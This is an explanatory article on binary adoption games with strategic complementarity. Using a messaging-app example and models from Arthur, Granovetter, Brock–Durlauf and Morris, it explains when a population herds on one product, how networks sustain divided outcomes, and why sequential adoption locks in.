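# Strategic Complementarity in Binary Adoption Games: When a Whole Population Settles on One Product Whatever Its Members Prefer

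## Two products, private tastes and the pull of other users

In economics and game theory, a binary adoption game models a population whose members each choose one of two products. Each product is worth more to a user the more other people use it. Each person also has a private taste for one of the two, but someone who prefers product B may still do better with product A because everyone else uses it. If this happens to enough people, the whole population can settle on one product, including those who prefer the other.

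Economists first encountered the problem when studying technology. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled agents choosing between technologies that compete for adoption. He found that market shares can become locked in, so that ordinary policy measures cannot always shift them, even when every individual chooses rationally. When the pull is social, the same kind of game is called the "critical mass" model. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes it as a binary choice made by people with differing preferences, where the gain from each option rises with the fraction of some reference group choosing it. Vasal (2023), in *Social herding in mean field games*, analysed a version with infinitely many players who choose repeatedly and look ahead, and reported that for some parameter values they all end up on one product "with probability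 1". Two questions recur in this work: how strong the pull must be to override private taste, and when a uniform outcome is certain rather than just possible.

### A worked example: two messaging apps

Take two messaging apps, A and B, that cannot exchange messages with each other. Sadler, in *Network Effects*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, lists messaging apps alongside the telephone and the fax machine as products that gain value when more people use them. Everyone in a town installs exactly one of the two apps, and each person's payoff is

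payoff = θa + Jam

A person's choice a is +1 for app A and −1 for app B. Their private taste θ (theta) is their own leaning before counting other users, positive if they like A and negative if they like B. The strongest private taste in the population is b. The adoption balance m is the share of people using A minus the share using B, so it runs from −1 (everyone on B) through 0 (an even split) to +1 (everyone on A). The complementarity strength J is the weight a person puts on other people's choices.

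Suppose that θ = −1 for Mira, so she prefers B, and that J = 2. If 60 per cent of the town uses A and 40 per cent uses B, then m = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. App A gives her −1 + 2 × 0.2 = −0.6 and app B gives her 1 − 2 × 0.2 = +0.6, so she installs B. If A's share grew large enough, she would install A instead.

| Share using A | m | Mira's payoff from A | Mira's payoff from B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
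| 60% | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | B |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | either |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | A |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | −1 | A |

Only the difference between the two columns affects a person's choice. A's payoff minus B's is 2(θ + Jm), so she chooses A when θ + Jm is above zero and B when it is below. Adding the same constant to both columns would change none of her choices, so a negative payoff does not mean that the app harms her.

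Because m is a balance of shares, an 80–20 division exerts the same pull in a village as in a large country. In other models, the payoff rises with the number of users. In one of Sadler's examples, a customer who likes A values it at 1 + cN, where N is the number of people who have already chosen A and c is a small positive number, and values B at c times the number who have chosen B. A lead of twenty users then has the same effect whether the totals are 1,020 and 1,000 or 20 and 0, even though the shares are very different. Models based on numbers and models based on shares can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether everyone must end up on one product.

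Vasal's payoff function puts a weight α on matching one's own taste and 1 − α on matching other people, so b = α and J = 1 − α in the notation above. When α is 0.1, the pull of a unanimous crowd is nine times as strong as private taste.

### Network effects and strategic complementarity

A network effect occurs when a product becomes more valuable to a user as more people use it. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, separates direct effects from indirect ones. In a direct effect, users benefit from each other, as when a telephone subscriber gains because somebody else gets a telephone. In an indirect effect, users benefit through a related market. For example, computer owners gain when more people own the same kind of computer, because more owners attract more and better software.

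A game has strategic complementarity when the gain from choosing one product over the other rises with the number or share of other people who choose that product. The term comes from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983), a working paper that became a journal article in 1985 and that concerns competing firms rather than users of a product. Two firms' moves are strategic complements if more aggressive play by one, such as a lower price, raises the other's marginal profit from playing aggressively too. A firm whose competitor cuts prices then has more reason to cut its own, even though the competitor's cut usually lowers its total profit.

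Cooper and John's *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (1988) later turned this into a general distinction. A "spillover" is an effect of one player's action on another player's payoff, while strategic complementarity is an effect on the other player's best choice. Either can occur without the other.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) defines network effects as requiring that one person's adoption of a product both benefits its other adopters (the total effect) and increases other people's incentive to adopt it (the marginal effect). When two networks compete, the total effect implies the marginal effect. If the value of A rises with A's users and the value of B rises with B's users, a person who moves from B to A makes A better and B worse, and both changes increase A's advantage over B.

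In other settings, one effect can occur without the other. A shop may lose business when rival shops start to accept a credit card, whether or not it accepts the card too. But if it loses more by refusing the card than by accepting it, its incentive to accept has risen, so there is a marginal effect without a total one. The reverse happens in an oligopoly. When one firm restricts its output, other firms that have kept their output low benefit from the higher price, but that price also tempts them to produce more.

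In the messaging game, J determines how much a switch to A changes both other people's payoffs and their incentive to choose A. Suppose newcomers raise A's balance by 0.1 when J = 2. Everyone on A gains 0.2 and everyone on B loses 0.2, so the advantage of A over B grows by 0.4 for everyone in town, whichever app they use or prefer. This shift in incentives causes the convergence on one product, which does not require the newcomers to benefit the town overall.

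### Best responses, equilibria and stability

A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what everyone else is doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is making a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. Suppose half the town has θ = +1 and half has θ = −1, with J = 2 as before. If everyone uses A, a B-lover gets 1 by staying and −1 by leaving, so "everyone on A" is an equilibrium. "Everyone on B" is an equilibrium for the same reason. Every player choosing the product he or she privately prefers is also an equilibrium, because m is then 0, the pull of other users is zero, and each person gets 1 from the preferred product and −1 from the other. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what people expect one another to do, and Klemperer describes such expectations as self-fulfilling.

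Other equilibria are unstable, meaning that a small disturbance grows, whereas in a stable equilibrium it dies out. Suppose all the A-lovers and exactly half of the B-lovers use A. A's share is then 75 per cent, every B-lover is indifferent between the apps, and nobody has a reason to move. But if a few more B-lovers switch to A, the balance rises above 0.5 and the remaining B-lovers want to follow. If a few switch back, the other B-lovers on A want to leave as well. Sadler calls this kind of unstable equilibrium a tipping point because it separates the situations that lead to one stable outcome from those that lead to another.

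Cooper and John give a slope test for games in which the action can vary by degrees, such as how much effort to put in. An equilibrium is locally unstable if a small rise in everyone else's action raises a player's best response by more than that amount. For a population choosing between two products, the test compares a small rise in the adoption balance with the rise it causes. The even split is stable because a slight lead for A converts nobody. At 75 per cent, any further rise sets off a rush to A, so that point is unstable.

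Strategic complementarity does not by itself produce several equilibria, as Cooper and John also stress. If J falls to 0.5 in the same town, a B-lover surrounded by A-users gets −0.5 from A and +0.5 from B, so she switches to B. The split outcome is then the only equilibrium.

### What counts as herding

Herding means that every player chooses the same product whatever their private taste. Vasal defines it in nearly the same way, as an action that does not depend on the player's privately known type. Identifying herding therefore requires knowing whether a player with the opposite taste would choose the same product, which cannot be determined from the number of users alone.

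A large majority can therefore form without herding. In a town where 80 per cent of people like A and J is 0.5, the other 20 per cent get −0.7 from A and +0.7 from B, so they stay with B. A has a majority there because most people like it. If J is 2, the same minority gets 0.2 from A and −0.2 from B, so its members switch to A and the town herds. Even a unanimous choice need not be herding. In Sadler's example, the first thirty customers in a new market all happen to prefer A, so all thirty choose it without going against their own tastes. Herding begins when a customer who prefers B sees A's lead and picks A anyway.

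Even when the whole population herds on one product, some people still prefer the other. Tastes in Vasal's game drift over time. In his worked case, a person whose app matches her taste changes taste with probability 0.1 in each round, and a person whose app does not match changes with probability 0.3. When α is 0.1, everyone uses B, and the share of people who prefer A settles at a quarter. At that share, equal numbers change taste in each direction: each round, 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 of the population switches to preferring B, and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 switches to preferring A.

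The herding in these examples differs from an information cascade, in which people infer quality from earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. Here, nobody learns about the apps' quality from the crowd.

Lock-in is a state in which all later adopters choose the same product. Once A's lead is so large that even customers who prefer B are better off choosing A, every new customer adds to the lead, so it never reverses. A population can herd temporarily without lock-in if tastes or payoffs change or people make mistakes.

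### Three meanings of "with probability one"

An event happens with probability one when the random histories in which it fails have a combined probability of zero, though such histories may still be conceivable. A fair coin could land tails on every toss forever, but the probability of that is zero, so heads eventually turns up with probability one. In work on adoption games, "with probability one" has at least three meanings, depending on where chance enters the model.

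In Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns, new users arrive one at a time in random order, choose permanently, and differ only in taste. The model treats one product's lead as a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by a chance step each time. The walk has absorbing barriers, which are levels from which the lead never returns. Almost every order of arrivals ends in lock-in, but the winner depends on whether A-lovers or B-lovers happen to arrive early. Arthur found that small historical events do not always average out and can determine the path of market shares.

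Chance averages out in an infinite population. If 100 people each prefer A or B on the toss of a coin, the share preferring A typically differs from one half by about five percentage points. Among a million people it differs by about a twentieth of a point, and in the limit it is exactly one half. The totals are then predictable even though each person remains unpredictable. Vasal's result that herding occurs with probability one applies to an infinite population, and it holds in the equilibrium he computed, for chosen parameter values, in which everyone uses B. Because his game treats the two products alike, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone uses A, so the result does not determine which product the players will adopt.

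The remaining meaning applies when people occasionally choose a product by mistake. No outcome is then permanent, because enough simultaneous mistakes can undo any of them. Over an unlimited run, the fraction of time the population spends in each state has a definite value with probability one. As mistakes become very rare, that fraction may approach one for a single outcome, which theorists call stochastically stable, although the population still leaves it again and again.

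The same tastes and the same pull can give a different answer under each meaning. In the half-and-half town with J = 2, suppose the population starts from the split outcome. If the crowd is infinite and makes no mistakes, the balance stays at zero and nobody moves, so the split is certain to last. If the town instead has 100 people who revise their choices every week and sometimes make mistakes, more than half of the fifty B-lovers will eventually pick A by mistake in the same week. A's share will then pass 75 per cent, and the other B-lovers will follow. The wait may be extremely long. If each person makes a mistake once in a hundred choices, the odds of this happening in any given week are below one in 10^37. The resulting herd is not permanent, since a similar number of simultaneous mistakes towards B would break it up. If people with these tastes arrive one at a time and choose for good,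 with payoffs that rise with the number of earlier users, the market locks in with probability one, and A and B are equally likely to win.

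## When everyone choosing the same product is an equilibrium

Suppose everyone in the town installs an app at the same moment and never revises the choice, unlike in Arthur's model, where later arrivals see what earlier people picked. In this one-shot game, everyone using app A is an equilibrium if the person who likes A least would still rather install it than be alone on B.

The person who dislikes A most has taste −b. When everyone else uses A, the balance m is 1, so A gives him −b + J and B gives him b − J. He keeps using A if J is at least b. Everyone else dislikes A less, so they keep using it too. The same argument with the signs reversed applies when everyone uses B. Herding on either product is therefore an equilibrium exactly when J ≥ b, which in Vasal's game means α ≤ 1/2.

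The number of people who dislike A doesn't affect whether everyone choosing A is an equilibrium. If J = 2, everyone in a town where 99 per cent of people have taste −1 can still choose A. But a single resident with taste −3 rules this out, because he would choose B even if everyone else chose A. Everyone choosing one product can also be an equilibrium when everyone choosing the other is not. If the strongest taste for A is 3, the strongest taste for B is 1 and J = 2, everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, but everyone choosing B is not, because the people with the strongest taste for A would switch.

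Sociologists reached the same condition in a different way. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join first. He adapted the idea from Thomas Schelling's models of residential segregation, in which people leave a neighbourhood once enough others of their own colour have left. In the app game, a person with taste θ prefers A once A's share of users passes (1 − θ/J)/2. Mira's threshold is the 75 per cent at which she was indifferent between the apps, and someone with no leaning has a threshold of 50 per cent. If a person's taste is stronger than J, the threshold is below zero or above 100 per cent, and other people's choices cannot change theirs. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, calls such people "stubborn", and the town has none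 of them when J ≥ b.

### From the expected balance to the actual one

The condition J ≥ b establishes that herding is possible. To find out what else is possible, start with the balance m that people expect and work out the balance that their choices would produce. Everyone whose taste is above −Jm picks A and everyone below it picks B, so

actual m = (share of people with θ > −Jm) − (share with θ < −Jm)

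An equilibrium is a value of m that this map leaves unchanged. Granovetter wrote the same rule in terms of population shares. If F(r) is the proportion of people whose threshold is r or less, the crowd settles at a share r where F(r) = r.

The slope of this map determines whether an equilibrium is stable, as in Cooper and John's test. If the expected balance rises by a small amount ε, the cutoff taste moves by Jε, and the people whose tastes lie in that strip switch from B to A. They make up a share Jfε of the town, where f is the density of tastes at the cutoff (the share of people per unit of taste). Each switch adds to A's share and subtracts from B's, so the actual balance m rises by twice that amount, 2Jfε. The slope is therefore 2Jf, and the equilibrium is stable if this is below one.

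So whether a small lead will keep growing depends on both J and how many people are close to indifferent at that moment. Three towns with different tastes show how much the second factor matters.

### Two camps

The first town is the half-and-half town from the earlier example, now with tastes +b and −b and any J greater than b. Its map has three flat steps. The actual balance is −1 if people expect a balance below −b/J, 0 if they expect one between −b/J and b/J, and 1 if they expect one above b/J. Each step contains one equilibrium, where the slope is zero, so both herds and the split outcome are stable.

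The split survives at any J because nobody is close to indifferent at m = 0. A stronger pull only narrows the range of expectations from which the town returns to the split. The share that A needs before the B-lovers switch to it falls from 75 per cent when J = 2b to 55 per cent when J = 10b and 50.5 per cent when J = 100b.

The split outcome also relies on the camps being nearly equal in size. If 60 per cent of the town likes A and everyone follows private taste, the balance is 0.2 and the pull on B-lovers is 0.2J, so they stick with B only while J is less than 5b. With an 80–20 division the limit is about 1.67b. Above the limit, the split outcome is no longer an equilibrium, although both herds are.

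### Tastes spread evenly

In the second town, tastes are uniform between −b and b, so there are as many people with a mild leaning as with a strong one. The density is 1/(2b) everywhere, and the map becomes

m → (J/b)m, capped at −1 and +1

When J is less than b, the map shrinks any lead. The town has a single equilibrium, at m = 0, in which everyone uses the product they privately prefer. When J is greater than b, the map magnifies any lead, so the even split is unstable and only the two herds are stable. With J = 2b, if people expect 55 per cent of the town to use A, 60 per cent will. If people then respond to each new share, it rises to 70, 90 and finally 100 per cent. In the town with two camps and the same J, an expected 55 per cent for A leads back to an even split.

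Both towns have the same J and the same strongest taste, and herding becomes possible at the same point in each, but only the uniform town has people with weak tastes. There, the B-lovers with the mildest tastes switch first, which leads those with slightly stronger tastes to switch, and so on up to the most reluctant person. This process can't start in the two-camp town because nobody's taste is weak enough to switch first.

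When J = b, the uniform map leaves every balance unchanged, so every division of the town is an equilibrium. Granovetter's best-known example lies at this boundary. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot stops at one person. The two crowds differ by only one member, but a newspaper would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as having a lone troublemaker.

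He also worked out what happens if each crowd of 100 is a random sample from a large city with these thresholds. In about half of the crowds, either nobody riots or one person does. A crowd's unanimity is therefore poor evidence of what its members wanted. It is less clear how far this fragility carries over to real groups. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that, in the threshold model, a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the collective result less sensitive to such changes in the group, and so more predictable.

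### Tastes with no upper limit

Both towns have a strongest taste. In many statistical models of choice there is none. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, analysed people who want to conform to others and whose remaining differences follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails that never quite reach zero. The equilibrium condition is

m = tanh(βh + βJm)

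Here h is the average taste in the population, positive if people lean towards A, and β is larger the more tightly tastes cluster around that average. The function tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 without reaching either.

The formula follows from the map. With logistic tastes, the share of people who pick A when they expect a balance of m is 1/(1 + e^(−2β(h + Jm))). The balance is twice that share minus one, which simplifies to tanh(β(h + Jm)). At the centre of the curve the density of tastes is β/2, so the slope 2Jf equals βJ.

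When h = 0, the town as a whole has no favourite. If βJ is 1 or less, the only equilibrium is an even split. If βJ exceeds 1, the even split is an unstable equilibrium, and there are also two stable equilibria in which one product dominates. Herding is incomplete even in these two, because some people prefer the other product so strongly that they would choose it whatever everyone else did.

| βJ | Share using the dominant product | Share who would refuse it even if everyone else used it |
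|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.25% |

In practice, the bottom row may be impossible to distinguish from herding. In theory the difference matters, because J ≥ b cannot hold when b is infinite. Proving that a whole population ends up on one product therefore requires either a limit on how strong tastes can be or another assumption with the same effect.

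The less favoured product can still dominate if the average preference for the other is not too strong. Let βJ = 2 and let A gradually improve, so that h rises from zero in a town where most people use B. The equilibrium with B on top survives until h reaches about 0.27J, by which point A's share has risen to only about 15 per cent. Any further improvement removes that equilibrium, and A's share jumps to about 99 per cent, the only equilibrium left.

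The logistic formula can describe people whose tastes differ but stay fixed, or people who each draw a new taste every time they choose. Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007) show in *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* that both cases give the same total shares in an infinite population, provided that the distribution of fixed tastes matches the choice rule and people with changing tastes repeatedly respond to the current shares. With fixed tastes, the 2 per cent who hold out are always the same people, whereas with new draws the holdouts keep changing.

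### When a lopsided market appears before herding is possible

Gordon and his co-authors looked for a rule that does not depend on the logistic curve. They studied distributions of tastes with a single peak and found that two stable equilibria can exist only if J is greater than 1/(2f), where f is the density at the peak. (Their own J is twice as large as the one used here because it multiplies the share of adopters rather than the balance.) For logistic tastes, the critical J is about 1.1 standard deviations. Above the critical J, two stable equilibria exist for some range of average tastes, and that range widens as J grows. Among distributions with the same standard deviation, those with a higher peak have a lower critical J.

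The J at which a lopsided market emerges can differ from the J at which herding becomes possible. Suppose the density of tastes falls linearly from a peak at zero to nothing at −b and b. The peak density is 1/b, so the even split becomes unstable once J exceeds b/2. At J = 0.75b, about 94 per cent of the town chooses one product in each stable equilibrium, and 6 per cent chooses the other. Everyone chooses the same product only when J reaches b.

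| Tastes (no favourite overall) | The even split loses stability when | Everyone on one product becomes an equilibrium when |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal camps, at −b and +b | never | J reaches b |
| Uniform from −b to b | J exceeds b | J reaches b |
| Tapering from zero to −b and b | J exceeds b/2 | J reaches b |
| Logistic | J exceeds 1/β | never |

Strong complementarity makes herding possible, but the distribution of tastes determines whether other equilibria also exist. Which equilibrium a town reaches depends on people's expectations and on chance. Whether people are better off there on average is a separate question.

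The single-peak pattern also appears when the alternative to a product is not using it. *Building a Sovereign Benchmark* (Dong and Wu, 2026) models financial institutions that decide whether to maintain the systems needed to use a government bond as a common reference for collateral and hedging. Maintaining them has a recurring cost, and the benefit rises with the share of other institutions that use the same bond. Nobody wants to pay the cost alone, so zero adoption is always an equilibrium. If the bond's quality (market depth combined with the share of the payoff that holders keep) is above a certain level, there are exactly two more equilibria, a tipping point and a stable equilibrium with higher adoption. The paper derives this count by assuming that the density of costs has one peak and that very low costs are rare.

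### Does more variety mean fewer equilibria?

Schmutzler (1998) and Herrendorf and colleagues (2000) argued that differences between people weaken the feedback from one person's choice to another's and make multiple equilibria less likely, which might suggest that a more varied population is less likely to herd. Ciccone and Costain (2004), in *On payoff heterogeneity in games with strategic complementarities*, examined when this is true, measuring feedback by the slope of the map from expected to actual behaviour.

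Much depends on what "more varied" means. By one common definition, a population becomes more varied when its members' tastes move away from the average while the average stays the same. Ciccone and Costain point out that this definition makes a population split between two extremes more varied than one spread evenly between them, even though everyone in the split population has the same taste as half of the others. They instead call a population varied when no large group has nearly the same taste, so that the density of tastes is flat.

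The towns above show why the choice of definition matters. Moving from uniform tastes to two camps increases the standard deviation of tastes from 0.58b to b and, when J is above b, adds a stable equilibrium, the even split. A larger standard deviation can therefore come with more stable equilibria. By the flat-density definition, the uniform town is the more varied one, and it has fewer stable equilibria, but it still has two.

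Ciccone and Costain prove that, in a two-option game, feedback of a given strength over a given range of m requires a minimum concentration of tastes. This limits how far apart equilibria can be when few people have similar tastes, but there may still be more than one. If the number of people who can be swayed stays fixed, any rearrangement of their tastes lowers the feedback at some values of m and raises it at others.

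If enough people cannot be swayed, there is only one equilibrium. When b grows from 1 to 4 in the uniform town with J = 2, half of the people have tastes stronger than 2 in one direction or the other and ignore the crowd. The slope of the map falls from 2 to 0.5, and the even split is the only equilibrium. Ciccone and Costain accept this mechanism but judge it "likely often to be quantitatively insignificant". Their doubt comes from macroeconomic examples such as attacks on a currency, where it is hard to believe that many holders would keep their money in place while others successfully attacked. For messaging apps, the corresponding test is whether many people would keep an app that none of their contacts used, and most people probably would not.

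A single equilibrium can also be far from an even split. Granovetter modelled a riot among 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25, so that a typical person would join once a quarter of the crowd had. When the standard deviation is small, hardly anyone has a threshold near zero, and the riot stalls at no more than about six people. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, the equilibrium jumps to nearly 100, because the wider spread includes enough people willing to start that the low equilibrium disappears. As the spread increases further, the number of rioters declines towards 50, because more people have thresholds that no crowd can meet.

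The link between variety among people and a unique equilibrium also depends on the choice being all or nothing. Ciccone and Costain illustrate this with a model of industrialisation by Matsuyama. When each worker must choose between farming and manufacturing, greater differences in ability can reduce several equilibria to one. When workers can instead vary their labour by degrees, similar differences can turn one equilibrium into several.

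### When only neighbours count

So far, each person has responded to the whole town's choices, but users of a messaging app care mainly about the people they write to. If we replace m in the payoff with the balance among a person's own contacts, the condition for herding stays the same, because when the whole town uses A, so do everyone's contacts. The most reluctant person still stays with A if J ≥ b. However, the range of other outcomes that can be equilibria changes.

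Consider a B-lover with taste −b. He prefers to stay on B as long as B's share among his contacts is greater than

½(1 − b/J)

When J = 2b this is a quarter. A group of B-lovers can therefore keep using B in a town where everyone else uses A, provided that each member has more than a quarter of his or her contacts inside the group. Someone with twenty contacts needs at least six of them in the group. When J = 10b the requirement rises to 45 per cent, and it never exceeds one half, however large J becomes. A group of B-lovers could not do this in the uniform town, because every member faced the same town-wide mix of A and B users.

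Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, developed the general theory of such groups. He calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a proportion p of their neighbours inside it. His players have identical payoffs and switch to a new action when at least a proportion q of their neighbours have adopted it. If a group starts on the old action and each member has more than 1 − q of their links inside the group, none of them ever switches. Morris proved that, in an infinite population, only cohesive groups can stop the new action from spreading. He also proved that if q is above one half, an action cannot spread from a finite group to everyone by best responses alone, whatever the network.

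The shape of the network determines how attractive a new product must be to spread. Suppose everyone has the same taste θ for A and nearly everyone uses B. The threshold q is (1 − θ/J)/2.

If people stand in a line and each has two neighbours, a pair of A-users will convert the whole line for any θ above zero. On a square grid, where each person has four neighbours, Morris's limit is q = 1/4, so θ must be at least half of J for A to spread. If people instead live in regions of nine, and each person knows everyone in their own region and one person in each of the two regions next door, the limit falls to one tenth and θ must be at least 0.8J. People in a tightly knit region can thus keep using a product that all of them like less.

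A population can stay divided between two apps even when nobody prefers either one. Suppose everyone on the square grid is indifferent between them (b = 0), and everyone east of a north-south line uses A while everyone west of it uses B. Each person on the border has three neighbours on their own side and one on the other, so nobody wants to switch. If these people responded to the whole population instead, any lead for one app would bring everyone to it. Morris showed that an equilibrium with both actions in use always exists for indifferent players if the number of people reachable in k steps grows more slowly than exponentially in k. This tends to hold where a person's friends are also friends with one another. He cites a study of school friendships in which the number of people reachable through best and second-best friends grew much more slowly than the number reachable through seventh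 and eighth-best friends. If the same pattern holds among app users, the less popular app should survive more easily when the apps are for close friends than when they are for loose acquaintances.

*Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) gives a way to find the groups that can sustain an action when people's tastes differ. The method starts with everyone taking the action, removes each person who would abandon it even then, and repeats this with those who remain until nobody else leaves. The people left form the largest equilibrium for that action. Starting with nobody and letting people join gives the smallest. The method works with any mixture of thresholds, including those of stubborn people, because it rescales each person's links so that everyone has the same threshold.

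The same peeling procedure shows how a group of people who prefer B can switch to A one after another. Let J = 2b, and let Mira, who again has the strongest taste for B, have ten contacts, three of whom also prefer B. With 30 per cent of her contacts on B, she can stay with it. But suppose one of those three has ten contacts of his own, and Mira is the only one of them who prefers B. With only 10 per cent of his contacts on B, he moves to A. That leaves Mira with 20 per cent, so she moves too. Langtry and colleagues found that such effects can be abrupt. In their small example network, halving the strength of one tie changes nobody's choice in the largest equilibrium, but a further cut of 2 per cent makes the two people the tie connects and a third person all drop the action.

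Dall'Asta studied random networks with differing thresholds and found that the number of these partial outcomes, which are equilibria with low or middling coordination, can grow exponentially with the number of people. A population whose members choose their best response to their neighbours can get stuck in one of them, even when everyone choosing the same product is also an equilibrium.

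## One adopter at a time: why lock-in is certain when payoffs count users

A population that chooses all at once can settle on one product, on an even split or, when only neighbours count, on something in between. Arthur's model rules out most of these outcomes by having people choose one after another. The economist Alfred Marshall had noticed long before that when several firms' costs fall as they grow, one eventually prevails, but he could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". Arthur treated the good start as a matter of chance, worked out the consequences in 1983 and published them in a journal as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

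### The rules

Everyone starts with an outdated machine and uses it until it fails. The owner must immediately replace it with A or B and keep the replacement for good. Machines already sold don't get later improvements, so a buyer's payoff depends only on how many people bought each product before her. She cannot wait for a better version, and no seller sets prices to win customers.

There are equal numbers of A-lovers and B-lovers, and their payoffs are:

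| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| A-lover | aR + r × (earlier buyers of A) | bR + r × (earlier buyers of B) |
| B-lover | aS + s × (earlier buyers of A) | bS + s × (earlier buyers of B) |

A-lovers have aR greater than bR, and their taste gap is aR − bR. B-lovers have bS greater than aS, and their taste gap is bS − aS. The weights r and s play the same role as J did earlier, but they multiply numbers of users instead of a balance of shares. Increasing returns to adoption means that r and s are both positive.

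Only the order of arrival is random. An observer who knows every payoff still doesn't know whose machine will fail next, so to the observer each arrival is equally likely to be an A-lover or a B-lover. Arthur calls the details the observer cannot see "historical small events".

### A random walk between two barriers

Let d be A's lead, the number of people who have bought A minus the number who have bought B. Take r = s = 1, with a taste gap of 5 for A-lovers and 2 for B-lovers, and suppose that indifferent buyers follow their own taste. When d = 2, A's extra users exactly offset a B-lover's taste, so she still buys B. When d reaches 3, she buys A. By the same reasoning, an A-lover buys B once d falls to −6.

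While A's lead over B (d) is between −5 and +2, everyone buys the product they prefer. Each A-lover who arrives raises d by one and each B-lover lowers it by one, so d moves like a running score of coin tosses. At +3 both types buy A, and at −6 both buy B, so these are absorbing barriers.

### Why the lead must reach a barrier

Wherever the lead stands between the barriers, eight A-lovers in a row would carry it to +3. The probability that the next eight arrivals are all A-lovers is (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. If we divide the arrivals into blocks of eight, the probability that the market is still open is at most 255/256 after one block and at most (255/256)^k after k blocks. The probability that the market never locks in is below this bound for every k, and the bound shrinks towards zero as k grows, so that probability must be zero.

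An endless alternation of A-lovers and B-lovers would keep both products going, but it is one of the histories whose combined probability is zero.

The argument also shows that the average wait is finite, and *Interesting problems*, a set of lecture notes on probability, uses it for this purpose. Here it gives an upper bound of 8 × 256 = 2,048 adoptions, far above the actual average.

### Who wins, and how long it takes

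One product's lead in users behaves like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game that ends when one player is broke. This is the gambler's ruin problem, and its solution gives each product's probability of lock-in.

Let u(d) be the probability that A wins when its lead is d. The next arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so u(d) is the average of u(d + 1) and u(d − 1). This means u rises in equal steps, from 0 at d = −6 to 1 at d = +3, so each of the nine steps is 1/9. The market opens at d = 0, six steps above d = −6, so A wins with probability 6/9, or 2/3.

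Each arrival adds one adoption to the average wait t(d), so t(d) is one more than the average of t(d − 1) and t(d + 1). The formula t(d) = (d + 6)(3 − d) satisfies this and is zero at both barriers. At d = 0 it equals 18, so lock-in takes 18 adoptions on average. *Gambler's ruin*, lecture notes from the University of Leeds, gives the same formula for a gambler who starts with £6 when the two players have £9 between them. If both taste gaps are 5, the barriers are at −6 and +6, each product wins half the time, and the average wait is 36 adoptions.

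In general, if A locks in at a lead of K and B at a lead of L, A wins with probability L/(K + L) and the average wait is K × L. A's chance is therefore better when A-lovers are hard to convert and B-lovers are easy to convert. Ignoring the rounding to whole numbers, K is the B-lovers' gap divided by s, L is the A-lovers' gap divided by r, and A's chance is

s × (A-lovers' gap) / [s × (A-lovers' gap) + r × (B-lovers' gap)]

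The 1983 paper appears to print B's chance of winning in place of A's, since its formula has r times the B-lovers' gap in the numerator. If B-lovers hardly care which product they get, their gap is close to zero and they all buy A as soon as it is one ahead. A should then be the strong favourite, with a chance of 6/7 if B still needs a lead of six to win over the A-lovers, but the printed formula puts A's chance near zero.

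The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* has the same error in its formula for equal numbers of each type. At a lead of +3 in the example, where A has already won, that formula puts A's probability of winning at zero. The appendix's formula for unequal numbers is correct.

How people break ties matters in markets this small. When indifferent people choose at random, as in the appendix, A's chance in the example rises from 67 to about 70 per cent, and the average wait falls from 18 adoptions to about 13.

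### When one taste is more common

If A-lovers and B-lovers are not equally common, the lead drifts towards the more popular product. Lock-in is still certain, because a run of eight A-lovers has a positive probability in every block.

A's chance of winning changes when A-lovers and B-lovers are not equally common. Let ρ be the share of B-lovers divided by the share of A-lovers. As A's lead climbs from B's barrier to A's, each step adds ρ times as much to A's chance as the step before, so the nine steps are in the proportions 1, ρ, ρ², ..., ρ⁸. A's chance at the start is the sum of the first six terms divided by the sum of all nine. If 60 per cent of arrivals are A-lovers, A wins 94 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent are, A wins 28 per cent of the time, even though its supporters have the larger taste gap.

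Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, point out that a head start works in a similar way. A product that enters the market first starts closer to its own barrier. In the equal-numbers example, a head start of two buyers raises A's chance from 6/9 to 8/9.

### Constant and diminishing returns

Until the lead reaches a barrier, it follows the same coin-toss random walk under any type of returns. The type of returns affects only what happens at the barrier.

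With constant returns (r = s = 0), there are no edges, so everyone follows private taste. The lead wanders without limit, but it grows more slowly than the market. After 10,000 adoptions a typical lead is about 100, which gives the leader a 50.5 per cent share, and the shares converge on one half.

Diminishing returns occur when a product becomes less attractive as more people use it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes costlier as the good dam sites run out. With r = s = −1 and the same taste gaps, A-lovers switch to B once A is six ahead, and B-lovers switch to A once B is three ahead. At those levels both types buy the product that is behind, so the lead shrinks. These reflecting barriers always keep A's lead between −3 and +6, so after 10,000 adoptions A's share is at most 50.03 per cent.

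Arthur compared the three cases on four properties:

| | Efficient | Flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Diminishing returns | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Increasing returns | not necessarily | no | no | no |

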